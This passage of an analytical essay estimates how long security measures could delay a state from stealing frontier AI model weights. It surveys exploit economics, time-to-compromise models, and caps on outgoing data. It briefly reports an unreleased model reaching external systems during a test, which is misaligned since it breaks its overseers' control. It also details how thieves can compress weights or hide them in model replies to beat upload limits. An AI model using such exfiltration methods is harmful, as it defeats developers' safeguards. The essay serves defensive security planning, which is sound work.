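Exposure doesn't reliably stop a campaign, either. Ivanti Connect Secure is a device that lets employees log in to a company's network from outside, with about 33,000 installations worldwide. TrendAI counts four major campaigns against it within 18 months. One of the attackers was a Chinese state-linked group that Google calls UNC5221. A zero-day the group had been using became public in January 2025. On 11 February Ivanti patched another flaw, and by mid-March UNC5221 was exploiting it against customers who had not installed the update. The group could therefore continue its attacks without finding another zero-day.

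UNC5221 also kept using the same family of tools, one of which selectively deletes log entries. TrendAI traced a security certificate from those tools to two hijacked machines first seen in July 2024, six months before anyone disclosed the zero-day. Those machines may have been the group's own test equipment, or they may have been early victims, in which case the attackers had half a year to work before the disclosure.

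The Ivanti case is good evidence that publicity alone doesn't make a state give up, but weaker evidence about a single, well-guarded target. UNC5221 could continue because some of its thousands of possible victims were slow to patch. A group that wants one company's weights can't switch to a more careless victim, and a company that installs updates within a day or two would have been safe from the March attacks.

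The larger difficulty is that forcing an attacker to make noise helps only if defenders notice it, and they often don't. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) searched antivirus records for attacks that used a flaw before it was disclosed and found that they typically lasted 312 days. Of the 18 flaws it identified, 11 had not previously been known to be used in zero-day attacks. According to RAND, most advanced hacking groups operate for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they know of never became public.

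### The price of one more attack

The prices given so far are for acquiring a capability from scratch. RAND warns against using them to judge how secure a system is. A state with an established hacking programme reuses the exploits, servers and trained staff it already has, and perhaps a foothold at one of the developer's suppliers. Its marginal cost of attacking one more target is therefore far below the full cost of building the capability. Even if a Chrome exploit costs $500,000 to acquire, an attack through Chrome can cost such a state much less.

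A RAND study of the US Marine Corps gives an idea of how much a state may have spent in advance. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, modelled the cost of keeping at least five working cyber weapons at all times. The Marines would have to keep buying replacements because old weapons stop working as software changes. The estimates ranged from $25 million to $75 million a year over five years, based on cost inputs that the study describes as rough.

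The stock costs less per operation when many operations share it. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a Washington Post report that RAND cites. If a stock costing $25 million to $75 million a year served that many operations, each one's share would be between about $108,000 and $325,000. The marginal cost of one more operation would be lower still, because the state would have paid for the stock anyway.

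The remaining costs are mostly staff time and the risk of losing the tools. The expected loss from that risk is p × L, where p is the chance that the operation exposes the tools and L is the loss if it does. For the $700,000 set of exploits described earlier, a 5% chance of exposure gives an expected loss of $35,000. A developer with excellent monitoring might raise the chance to 50%, and the expected loss to $350,000. A state that thinks a frontier model is worth hundreds of millions of dollars will accept either expected loss.

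But L can be much larger than the price of new exploits. If twenty other operations depend on the same tools, exposing them may end some of those operations or lead their victims to look for intruders. Charrier and colleagues found that Chinese groups now share exploits more widely. This makes one more attack even cheaper but puts more operations at risk each time. A careful agency can limit the damage by keeping its best tools for targets that watch less closely and using cheap ones against a target that watches closely. However, a good defence is most likely to stop the cheap tools.

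RAND's warning is therefore a strong objection to any claim that security will make stealing weights too expensive for a state, but a weaker objection to the claim that security will slow a state down. A developer can still make a state's existing hacking tools useless by removing common software, designing its own access controls, or isolating the weights from the equipment that state hackers already know how to break. The state then has to develop something new for this one target, at closer to full cost, which takes time however large its budget. Safe makers get a similar effect by putting the glass plates in a different place in each safe. These measures don't help if the state already controls someone or something inside the new defences.

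### Bug-finding by AI

AI changes both what it costs an attacker to find a flaw and how long the flaw stays secret. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) describes a flaw's value as the expected payoff from the access it gives, minus the costs of finding it, combining it with others, maintaining it, risking exposure and letting it age. He argues that AI is shortening the time involved on both sides.

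The developers of the web browser Firefox were among the partners who received Anthropic's Mythos Preview model before any wider release. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that they fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic has an interest in making its model look powerful, and the count doesn't separate flaws that a spy could use from minor ones. Still, anyone holding a Firefox zero-day that spring had good reason to worry that it would be fixed.

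If the search for Firefox flaws continued at 20 times the old pace, and a flaw's chance of coming to light rose in proportion, each year would be equivalent to twenty years of searching at the old pace. At BUSBY's old rate of 5.7% a year, a flaw would then have a 69% chance of coming to light within a year. That is surely too high as a forecast, because the April figure probably includes a backlog that the developers could clear only once.

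Across all software the change has been smaller. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined flaws disclosed and exploited since January 2025. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. If the chance of rediscovery had doubled too, a zero-day would have an 11% chance of being rediscovered within a year, and a chain of four would have a 37% chance of losing at least one. The flaws that AI finds are also more serious on average. Half let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest.

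Attackers are benefiting as well. Google said in 2026 that it had caught hackers using an AI model to find a zero-day and build an attack on it, which they planned to use on a large scale. According to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google believes its discovery may have prevented the operation. Zero-days in use rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, a much smaller increase than the doubling in disclosures.

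Flaws that already have a patch account for more of the growth. Hackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the patch fixed, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. AI speeds up each step. Google recorded 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Subtracting the zero-days leaves roughly 2.6 patched flaws a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026. Google's researchers say the total rose because attackers quickly exploited serious flaws, rather than because of "a flood of new zero-days", according to Greig's *Google* (2026), a report in The Record.

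An AI agent run by security researchers found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by November Google and its subsidiary Mandiant had found an AI system exploiting flaws that already had patches, with no human involved. A developer that takes two weeks to install updates now leaves an easy route open to many kinds of attacker, and a state that finds this route doesn't have to use up a zero-day.

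So exploits are probably becoming both cheaper to find and shorter-lived. We can't yet check this against market prices, because TrendAI's lists date from early 2026, before Mythos Preview reached its first partners. The balance will also vary with the software. Phones receive minor updates every 20 days on average, according to Tierney and colleagues, so a newly found flaw can disappear quickly. For business network equipment and email servers, they estimated that exploited flaws had been usable for an average of 1,115 days, based on only ten examples.

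The programs that run AI models are another weak point. Google counted 212 flaws disclosed in 2026 in software such as vLLM and Ollama, which load a model's weights and answer users' requests. Nearly a quarter either left an interface open without a login or let an outsider send requests through the server. A developer that uses such software has to keep up with patches on the machines that hold the weights.

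If flaws are discovered faster, a state can't rely on a stock of exploits it built years ago and has to keep replacing them. A state with its own capable AI models can do that, and stealing a better one would help. If it used four zero-days to steal a model as good at finding them as Mythos Preview, it could probably replace them within weeks. But an insider lost in the same operation would take about as long to replace as before.

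## How long would a given set of defences hold?

A state needs more time to steal a model if it has to find new exploits or recruit an insider, and a developer deciding what to pay for that delay has to estimate its length. Time to compromise is how long a given attacker needs to defeat a given set of defences. Nobody can know it in advance, so a useful estimate gives the probability that the defences will hold for a given period, such as a 90% chance that they will hold for a year.

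Claims about AI security usually omit how likely the defences are to hold and for how long. "Secure against a state" could mean that a system would probably withstand attack for the next month, or that it would almost certainly withstand a ten-year campaign. RAND's security levels specify the attacker but not the period.

The wording is loosest at the top of the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force, defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" the top-priority operations of the most capable states. One reader might take "plausibly" to mean a 20% chance and another 70%, and neither would know whether that chance applied to a month or a decade. Anthropic's safety policy has a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises it for being vague about the resources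 containment should get and setting no numerical threshold for the measures to meet.

### Two definitions with numbers

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over a few years. Its security supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), quantifies RAND's five security levels. To reach a level, defences must have a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the matching class from stealing the weights in under two months.

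The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a different definition in an online discussion about preparing for AI that makes AI research ten times faster. He wanted security strong enough that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80–90% chance of failing over two years, which he thought roughly matched SL5.

The two are easier to compare as monthly risks. Suppose the risk of theft is the same in every month of the attack, and call it λ. The chance that the defences still hold after t months is then

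P(t) = e^(−λt)

Under Dean's definition, P(2) is 0.95, so λ = −ln(0.95)/2 = 0.0256, or about 2.6% a month. The average time until theft is 1/λ, or 39 months.

| Definition | Monthly risk | Holds for 2 months | Holds for 1 year | Holds for 2 years | Average time to theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean: 95% over two months | 2.6% | 95% | 74% | 54% | 39 months |
| Greenblatt, lower figure: 80% over two years | 0.9% | 98% | 89% | 80% | 9 years |
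| Greenblatt, higher figure: 90% over two years | 0.4% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 19 years |

Dean's 95% requirement allows about three to six times as much risk each month, even though it sounds stricter. If a system only just met it, its weights would have a 26% chance of being stolen within a year.

The averages can mislead. Even if the average time to theft is 39 months, there is a 14% chance of theft in the first six months and a 50% chance within 27 months. The 19-year figure is only another way of expressing a small monthly risk, because no developer will run the same system for that long.

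### Could anyone meet the two-year standard?

A commenter called jbash, who described bitter experience in formal security work, told Greenblatt that his standard could not be met. jbash first took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three highest aims, on a par with its own survival, and wrote that the only way to get 80% protection against that for two years was not to create the model. Greenblatt explained that he meant one of the year's three most important cyberattacks, equivalent to RAND's OC5. jbash still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file that people were using from such an attacker for two years.

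jbash's argument was partly that RAND's recommended measures would not work, because RAND had left out many standard spying techniques. The other part was that no company would adopt the measures anyway, above all the isolated network and the controls on suppliers. Clients who had asked jbash for high assurance would refuse the one measure that could provide it, then install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. jbash saw the start of this in RAND's own list, which calls for a completely isolated network and also for strict limits on its external connections.

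The prediction that nobody would adopt such measures now looks a little less certain. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires a network with no outside connections, and the contributors it acknowledges include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. But the draft is not binding, and Anthropic's isolated environments were still prototypes in October 2026.

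There is less reason to doubt jbash on whether the measures would work. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They also leave open whether long-distance links between sites can withstand a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts protecting weights from top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. Still, Greenblatt was stating a requirement and jbash was answering from experience, and neither derived a probability from data.

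Even if jbash is right, the delay could be long. Defences with an even chance of lasting two years would fall far short of Greenblatt's standard. If the risk of theft were constant, its rate would be 2.9% a month, and the theft would take 35 months on average. Such defences would come close to meeting Dean's definition.

### Repeated attempts

These figures describe one attacker's campaign, but a valuable model may attract several. RAND points out that when many operations are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than any single operation's chance. If ten independent operations each have a 5% chance, the combined chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To reduce that to 5%, the developer would have to cut each operation's chance to about 0.5%.

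Ten attempts are plausible. Dean estimates that there are over 100 OC4 operations a year worldwide, against all targets, and several agencies of one state might each try to steal the same model.

The operations may not be independent, though. If all ten rely on the same flaw in the same firewall, they will succeed or fail together, and the total chance stays near 5%. If each team learns from the last one's failure, the total can exceed 40%. A developer worried about losing a lead over one country needs to count only that country's attempts, but one worried about anyone having the model has to count everyone's.

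### Calculating the time from the system itself

One way to estimate a probability such as 95% is to calculate the time to compromise from the flaws in a system and the skill of the attacker. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, developed a model at Idaho National Laboratory that estimates how many days an attacker needs to take control of one computer of the kind that controls industrial equipment.

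An attacker who already has an exploit for one of the machine's known flaws needs one working day on average to compromise it. An attacker without an exploit has to find or write one, trying the known flaws in turn at 5.8 days each. If none of them is usable, the attacker must wait for a new flaw or discover one, and new flaws are assumed to turn up every 30.4 days on average.

The chance of having an exploit ready is

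P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k)

Here v is the number of known flaws on the machine, m is the number of exploits the attacker already has, and k is the number of known flaws in all software, which was 9,447 in the database they used. They assumed that an expert has 450 exploits. The weakest machine in their case study had 19 flaws that would give an attacker full control, so P₁ was 60%. The model assumes that an expert can exploit any known flaw, so the other 40% of the time the expert succeeds on the first try, in 5.8 days. The expected time is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or 2.9 days.

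The case study compared the control system before and after a security upgrade. The estimates for the weakest machine, in days, were:

| State of the machine | Novice | Beginner | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade (19 known flaws) | 55.5 | 13.2 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| After the upgrade (11 known flaws) | 79.1 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| If it had no known flaws | 193.4 | 92.0 | 45.9 | 21.0 |

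Scanning software found 154 serious flaws across the whole system before the upgrade and 21 afterwards, a fall of 86%. Yet the expert's estimated time to break in rose by less than a day, because the weakest machine, on the easiest route in, still had 11 flaws. A developer that reported only the total number of flaws fixed would make the gain in time look much larger than it was.

Most of the model's inputs are guesses. The novice's 50 exploits came from a public website, but the researchers assumed the higher numbers for more skilled attackers. One member of the team judged which of 20 sample flaws each kind of attacker could exploit. The researchers picked one working day for a prepared attacker "somewhat arbitrarily". They had compared an experiment in which pairs of amateurs broke in within about four hours with a specialist's estimate of a few days. They acknowledged that they had not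 validated the results.

The model's expert is also much weaker than a state. If a machine has no known flaws, the expert needs three weeks to find a new one. Under the model's assumptions, a state that already has a suitable zero-day exploit needs one day. Fixing every known flaw therefore multiplies the expert's time by seven but does not slow that state.

### From one machine to a network

An attacker who wants a model's weights has to get through several machines. McQueen's team later turned their estimates into compromise graphs, which *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes. Each point on the graph is a stage of the attack, and each line between points is labelled with the estimated time for that step. Adding the times along the quickest path gives the estimated time to reach the target. A defender can compare this time with and without a new firewall, for example.

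*Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* (Leversage and Byres, 2008) develops a similar method. It divides the network into zones and models the attacker's moves with Markov chains, in which the chance of each next step depends only on where the attacker is now. It also borrows from biologists' models of predator behaviour. Adding up the estimated time for each step gives a range for the average time to compromise at a given level of attacker skill.

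The burglary rating of safes inspired this method of estimating how long defences would hold, according to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019). The inputs include the attacker's skill, in three levels, and the average number of flaws in each zone. Nobody has a validated way to estimate some of these inputs. McQueen and colleagues had already doubted that the assumptions behind Markov chains suit an intelligent opponent. These chains assume that the next step depends only on the current state, but a hacker who found an administrator's password two steps ago still has it and may use it later.

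### Checking the models

Newer data haven't solved the problem. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt (2023), in *Estimating Time-To-Compromise for Industrial Control System Attack Techniques Through Vulnerability Data*, updated the Idaho model and applied it to six combinations of equipment and flaw. The estimates for a novice ranged from 37 to 5,823 days, while the estimate for an expert was six days in every case.

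The six days came almost directly from one input, the time needed to write an exploit. The researchers took a usual range of 6 to 37 days from Ablon and Bogart's zero-day study and assigned the fastest time to experts. They also assumed that experts could exploit every flaw. Under those two assumptions, the type of equipment hardly affects an expert's time, so the result isn't evidence that real experts find every system equally easy to exploit.

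The novice's estimate was 37 days because the database gave the same date for all four flaws of that type, so the formula used an interval of zero between new flaws. When the researchers used an average interval of 14 days instead, the estimate rose to 258 days. They also compared their results with a survey in which most ethical hackers said they could break in within one to five hours of finding a weakness. To explain the gap, they suggested that industrial systems might be slower to break into than ordinary ones, or that the two time scales didn't match.

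Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012) tested simpler measures on better data in *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*. Using logs from an international cyber defence exercise with more than 100 participants, they compared 18 measures with the time that 34 successful attacks had taken. All the measures were built from the standard severity scores that security databases give to flaws. The scores alone did not predict the times accurately. Measures that used all of a system's flaws did better than those that used only the worst one, which gives some support to counting flaws as the Idaho team did. But the sample included only successful attacks, so it left out any target that survived to the end of the exercise, which would have had a longer time than the data could show.

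A survey of earlier attempts to quantify security, cited in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, called quantified security "a weak hypothesis" because researchers had rarely tested and refined their methods. Models that estimate how long defences would hold are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting a specific time. If an error in the inputs affects two designs equally, the better design may still rank higher even when both estimates are wrong by months.

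If such a number becomes a target, people may score well on it without improving security. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a contest for programs that find and fix software flaws automatically, and scored them on both security and keeping services running. One competitor simulated an entry that did nothing and concluded it would have come third.

### Expert judgement and practice attacks

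Expert opinion can cover bribery, burglary and other routes that a count of software flaws leaves out. RAND's feasibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, roughly represent the chance that a single operation could carry out a given attack. They are hard to convert into a time to compromise because they do not refer to a set period, are generally based on an average technology company with basic SL1 defences, and count an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The experts also agreed much more about weak attackers than about OC4 and OC5, so the ratings are least reliable for states.

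Dean used anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops, which showed a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Respondents also tended to think that reaching SL5 would take more than six months and a top-priority government effort. They thought it plausible that even a group of 200 heavily scrutinised employees would include a spy or someone being coerced.

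Dean starts by assuming that 0.5% of the employees with access to a leading American company's most valuable research are passing it to the other side, roughly the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a group of 200 has a 63% chance of including at least one spy. At 1%, Dean's figure for 2026, the chance is 87%.

Answers to the question about theft before 2030 are weaker evidence of how long any one company's defences would last. Someone who thought in April 2025 that such a theft was 90% likely would be assuming an average risk of about 4% a month. But that risk covers every American developer and every state, and it depends on whether a state tries at all. People who attend AI security workshops also probably worry about theft more than most of their colleagues.

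Practice attacks come closer to direct evidence. A developer can hire a red team, security specialists who try to break in as a real attacker would. If ten specialists reach the weights in six weeks, a state could probably do it too, and the developer learns which route to close.

A failed attempt is much weaker evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a red team's chance of success over two months is at most 5%, a developer would need 59 failures in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Running the tests one after another would take almost ten years, and the system would have changed long before the end. A hired team also can't blackmail employees, plant a spy years in advance or spend $1 billion. Its failure may reassure a developer about criminals, but it shows little about whether an OC5 operation would fail.

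### Why the true time could be shorter

States' operations don't produce a constant monthly risk. An OC5 operation can last for years, while Dean's definition covers only two months. Suppose a state needs a year to prepare and then has a 10% chance of success each month. The chance of theft in the first two months is zero, so the defences easily pass Dean's test. By the end of the second year, the chance is 72%. The state could also finish preparing before the developer has trained the model, which would then face the 10% risk from its first month.

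An intruder who stays hidden after the first theft can take later models by the same route. If the intruder stays hidden for two years and the developer produces a model every six months, one break-in could yield four models. So even if the first theft takes 39 months on average, the developer could lose models more often than once every 39 months.

Shared flaws also make layers of defence weaker than they look. If three layers each have a 20% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail is only 0.8%. If all three run the same operating system, and there is a 5% chance that the attacker can exploit a flaw in it that defeats every layer, the total rises to almost 6%. McQueen and colleagues acknowledged that their model ignored such dependencies. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on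 each link between sites, to reduce the risk of a shared flaw.

There is too little historical data to correct these estimates. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Suppose five developers had each held weights worth stealing for three years, giving 15 developer-years without a publicly confirmed theft. If every theft became public, that record would be good evidence against a rate higher than one theft per developer every five years. If only one theft in four became public, it would be equally good evidence only against a rate higher than one every 15 months. Even one in four may be too high, given how few top-tier state attacks become public.

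Attackers are also getting faster, which leaves defenders less time to respond. The security company CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to move from the first machine they enter to another one. *Mean Time to Breach* (Vakulov, 2026) cites an average of 48 minutes from CrowdStrike's 2025 report, and *The New SLA* (Greg Anderson) reports that the average fell to 29 minutes in 2025. These figures cover only one step of a break-in, by criminals on ordinary company networks, so they don't show how long a state would need to reach model weights.

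AI could shorten the earlier steps as well. In the Idaho model, the expert takes 21 days to compromise a machine with no known flaws, about 15 to find a new flaw and 6 to write the exploit. If attackers found flaws twice as fast, in line with the rise in disclosures during 2026, and AI cut the writing to one day, the total would fall to under nine days.

The monthly risk could also fall, because a developer's own AI tools may find and fix the flaws first. A two-year estimate is very sensitive to changes in this risk. If it doubles in the second year, defences that only just meet Dean's definition have a 40% chance of lasting both years, down from 54%.

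## How much can limits on outgoing data slow the copying?

Estimates of how long defences will hold depend heavily on guesses about the attacker's skill. The time it takes to copy the weights out over a network is much easier to calculate, because the file is so large. If a developer caps the amount of data that can leave a data centre each day, even an attacker who controls every computer inside needs at least this long to send out a full copy:

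days = S / (C × L)

Copying the weights out takes S/(L × C) days, where S is the size of the weights, L is the daily limit on outgoing data, and C is the factor by which the attacker can compress the file before sending it. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, an uncompressed two-terabyte model takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. If the attacker can compress it by a factor of 16, that falls to 125 days, and with a factor of 100 it falls to 20 days. These figures don't include the time needed to break in.

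### Hardware limits

RAND includes such a cap in its SL4 measures. It recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with low-bandwidth cables, because it no longer trusts software at that level. As an example, it suggests limiting the data that leaves the protected machines each year to 5% of the size of the weights, or 100 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model, though it says the right figure needs more research.

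| Size of the copy | At 1 gigabyte a day | At RAND's 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full file (2 terabytes) | 2,000 days | 20 years |
| Shrunk 16 times (125 gigabytes) | 125 days | 15 months |
| Shrunk 100 times (20 gigabytes) | 20 days | 73 days |

RAND expects attackers to shrink the weights before copying them out, so it advises developers to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. It also warns that part of a model, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities, and that limits on outgoing data may fail if much smaller models become dangerous.

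At SL3, RAND would limit only certain uses of the weights. Researchers who need to run their own code on the weights might each get a quota of one gigabyte of output a month, with no more than 50 such accounts. A spy with one account would need 167 years to take out two terabytes this way. Someone who took over all 50 accounts would need 40 months, or two and a half months if the file were one-sixteenth the size.

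In *Activating ASL3 protections* (2025), Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its systems. Its security systems can also block a flow that looks unusually large. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to take the weights before anyone noticed. It gave no figure, and the controls are part of its ASL-3 protections, which aren't aimed mainly at states.

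OpenAI has described restrictions on network access, which differ from a cap on the volume of outgoing data. Its *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* sets out a policy of blocking all outgoing connections except those on an approved list, which limits where data can go but not how much can be sent. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it was tightening network access across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test.

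RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about caps on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. How useful or disruptive they are depends largely on whether the model has customers.

### Making room for customers

A developer can't limit outgoing data to less than the text it has to send its users. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model also takes up about a terabyte. A limit just high enough for that text would therefore let a full copy out in a day. RAND's limit of 5% of the model a year, applied to a two-terabyte model, would allow less than a three-thousandth of that traffic. It could suit a model that only researchers use, but not a popular chatbot.

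The estimate may also be too low. Rinberg bases it on the number of tokens handled by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, but multiplying the inputs gives about four terabytes a day rather than the estimated one. In reply to a commenter, Rinberg largely accepted a range of one to ten terabytes of text a day from each data centre, for models of one to ten terabytes.

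One remedy is to compress the text. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposed keeping a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, outside the protected data centre. This model predicts each word of the strong model's answer, so the data centre has to send very little when the prediction is good.

In a blog post, Greenblatt imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that wrote a short book for every person on Earth. Compressed to a tenth of a bit per token, the books would fit into 10 terabytes, so a thief who took over all the outgoing traffic would get only a tenth of the model. But in a small experiment for the post, compression reached just under one bit per token, and a tenth of a bit looked unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights, or as much as 10 to 100 copies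 of a model that filled only one to ten terabytes.

In later experiments, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*) compressed real conversations between users and chatbots. A general language model reduced the text to 18% of its original size, and versions adapted to particular topics reduced it to 9%. Rinberg estimates that this would lengthen the one-day theft to 5 to 10 days, and that having the model rewrite its answers more briefly could lengthen it to about 20.

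Another method is based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model attempts a problem, asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions, and revises its answer, so only ten bits have to leave the data centre. If this always worked, the theft would take 250 days. But the small model corrected only 23–72% of its wrong answers on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones.

An attacker who uses the whole allowance is also easy to notice. One commenter on Rinberg's post pointed out that OpenAI's customers would complain if every request failed for 24 hours. Using only a tenth of the traffic would make the theft take ten times as long. A careful attacker might instead hide the stolen data inside replies that look normal.

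In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), one of them from Anthropic, tested a defence against hiding stolen weights in a model's replies. A separate, isolated server checks whether the model would have produced each reply. For an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hidden data. In their example of a one-terabyte model with about a terabyte of daily traffic, the check would lengthen a theft from one day to over 200.

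A limit on outgoing data slows only a thief who wants to stay hidden. One willing to set off the alarm can still send data at the full rate, and if the whole file leaves within a day, the developer may not respond in time. A tight cap and good monitoring therefore depend on each other.

### Shrinking the weights

Compression also helps the thief. Companies already shrink models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model has to run quickly. A thief can accept a much smaller, damaged copy and repair it later with some additional training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports 16-fold to 100-fold compression with little loss of quality.

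The full tests used two small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, with about 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The post-repair scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. The compression figures assume that the original model uses 16 bits per weight.

| Model | Uncompressed | Lightest compression | Middle | Heaviest compression |
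|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 56.5% | 55.5% (8 times) | 54.9% (14 times) | 48.4% (28 times) |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.5% | 65.5% (5 times) | 61.2% (7 times) | 48.5% (11 times) |

The claim of 16-fold compression is based on the smaller model's middle result, which is closer to 14-fold. At that level, the model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, but it got noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, where the average probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about a third. The larger model lost 22 points on MMLU even though it was compressed less. Brown and colleagues trained it on only a twentieth as much text to repair the damage from compression, which may explain some of the difference, and a state could use far more.

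The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker. It comes from Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, which seemed to withstand 160-fold compression. But the test measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. There were also signs that larger models are easier to compress, which would make limits on outgoing data less effective for frontier developers. For now, a developer should plan for roughly 16-fold compression and treat 100-fold as a serious possibility.

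A thief who compresses the weights even 16-fold cancels most of the delay a developer gains by compressing its text. If text compression lengthens a theft from one day to 10, a thief who compresses the weights 16-fold can finish in 15 hours.

Brown and colleagues also modelled the theft of a 3.6-terabyte model, about the size they assume for GPT-4. The attacker controls up to 200,000 customer accounts and can hide stolen data in up to a tenth of what each account receives. At those upper limits, the theft takes:

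| What each account receives per day | Full file | File shrunk 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, an image and half an hour of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and half an hour of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance each day that the developer notices. In the text-only case, compression then raises the attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed from 0.2% to 83%. If the developer had a 5% chance of noticing each day, the attacker's chance would be below 0.01% even with compression. The table also shows how much data a thief could send out through images, speech and video. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model's weights on servers that send out only text and producing the other media elsewhere.

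They tested three further defences. Training a model so that its weights are harder to compress made the compressed file only 3–10% larger, which would lengthen a 125-day theft to at most 138 days. Another defence keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. They found a way to undo the rearrangement, although recovering a whole model at once was much harder than recovering one layer.

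They preferred forensic watermarks, which are tiny changes to the weights that record when and where a copy was made. Adding one took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, though they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark doesn't slow the current theft, but it may help a developer find the leak and close it before the next one. To read the watermark, the developer needs the stolen weights themselves, which a spy agency running the model in secret is unlikely to let anyone see.

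### Three months in AI 2027

In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals a model called Agent-2 in early 2027. OpenBrain, the fictional leading American company, responds by closing many of the fast connections out of its data centres to limit how fast data can leave. Its next model, Agent-3, fills about 10 terabytes at full precision. According to the scenario, stealing it in a similar way would take over three months, a level of protection it calls "3-month SL4", and the restrictions slow research fairly little. Dean treats restricting these connections as the main challenge even in reaching SL3.

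Sending 10 terabytes in three months means sending about 110 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a copy 16 times smaller would take six days to send, and one 100 times smaller would take less than a day. For a copy compressed 16-fold to still take three months, OpenBrain would have to limit its outgoing traffic to about 7 gigabytes a day. That may be enough if only its own researchers use the model, but it would be far too little for a popular public service. The scenario doesn't claim that the cap would stop an OC5 operation, and relies on American intelligence to notice China preparing one.

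Greenblatt, who had commented on AI 2027 before its release, later said that China would probably have stolen the full weights again. He had become less optimistic about upload limits because developers were training smaller models and stronger compression seemed possible. In 2024 he had estimated about a 25% chance that limits could cheaply stop theft over the network, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

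In a later comment on his 2024 post, Greenblatt gave OpenAI's o1-mini as an example of a smaller model. He guessed, with very low confidence, that it had about 100 billion weights. At four bits each, they would fill 50 gigabytes, which an attacker could take in 50 days at a gigabyte a day, without the heavier compression that Brown and colleagues tested. But he noted that models like o1-mini do much of their reasoning in text that the developer doesn't have to send to users. This reduces outgoing traffic, so the developer could set a tighter cap.

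His doubts are well founded for small models and for models with many users, but weaker for a multi-terabyte model that stays inside the company, where the developer can set a much lower limit than the one in AI 2027.

### Ways around the cap

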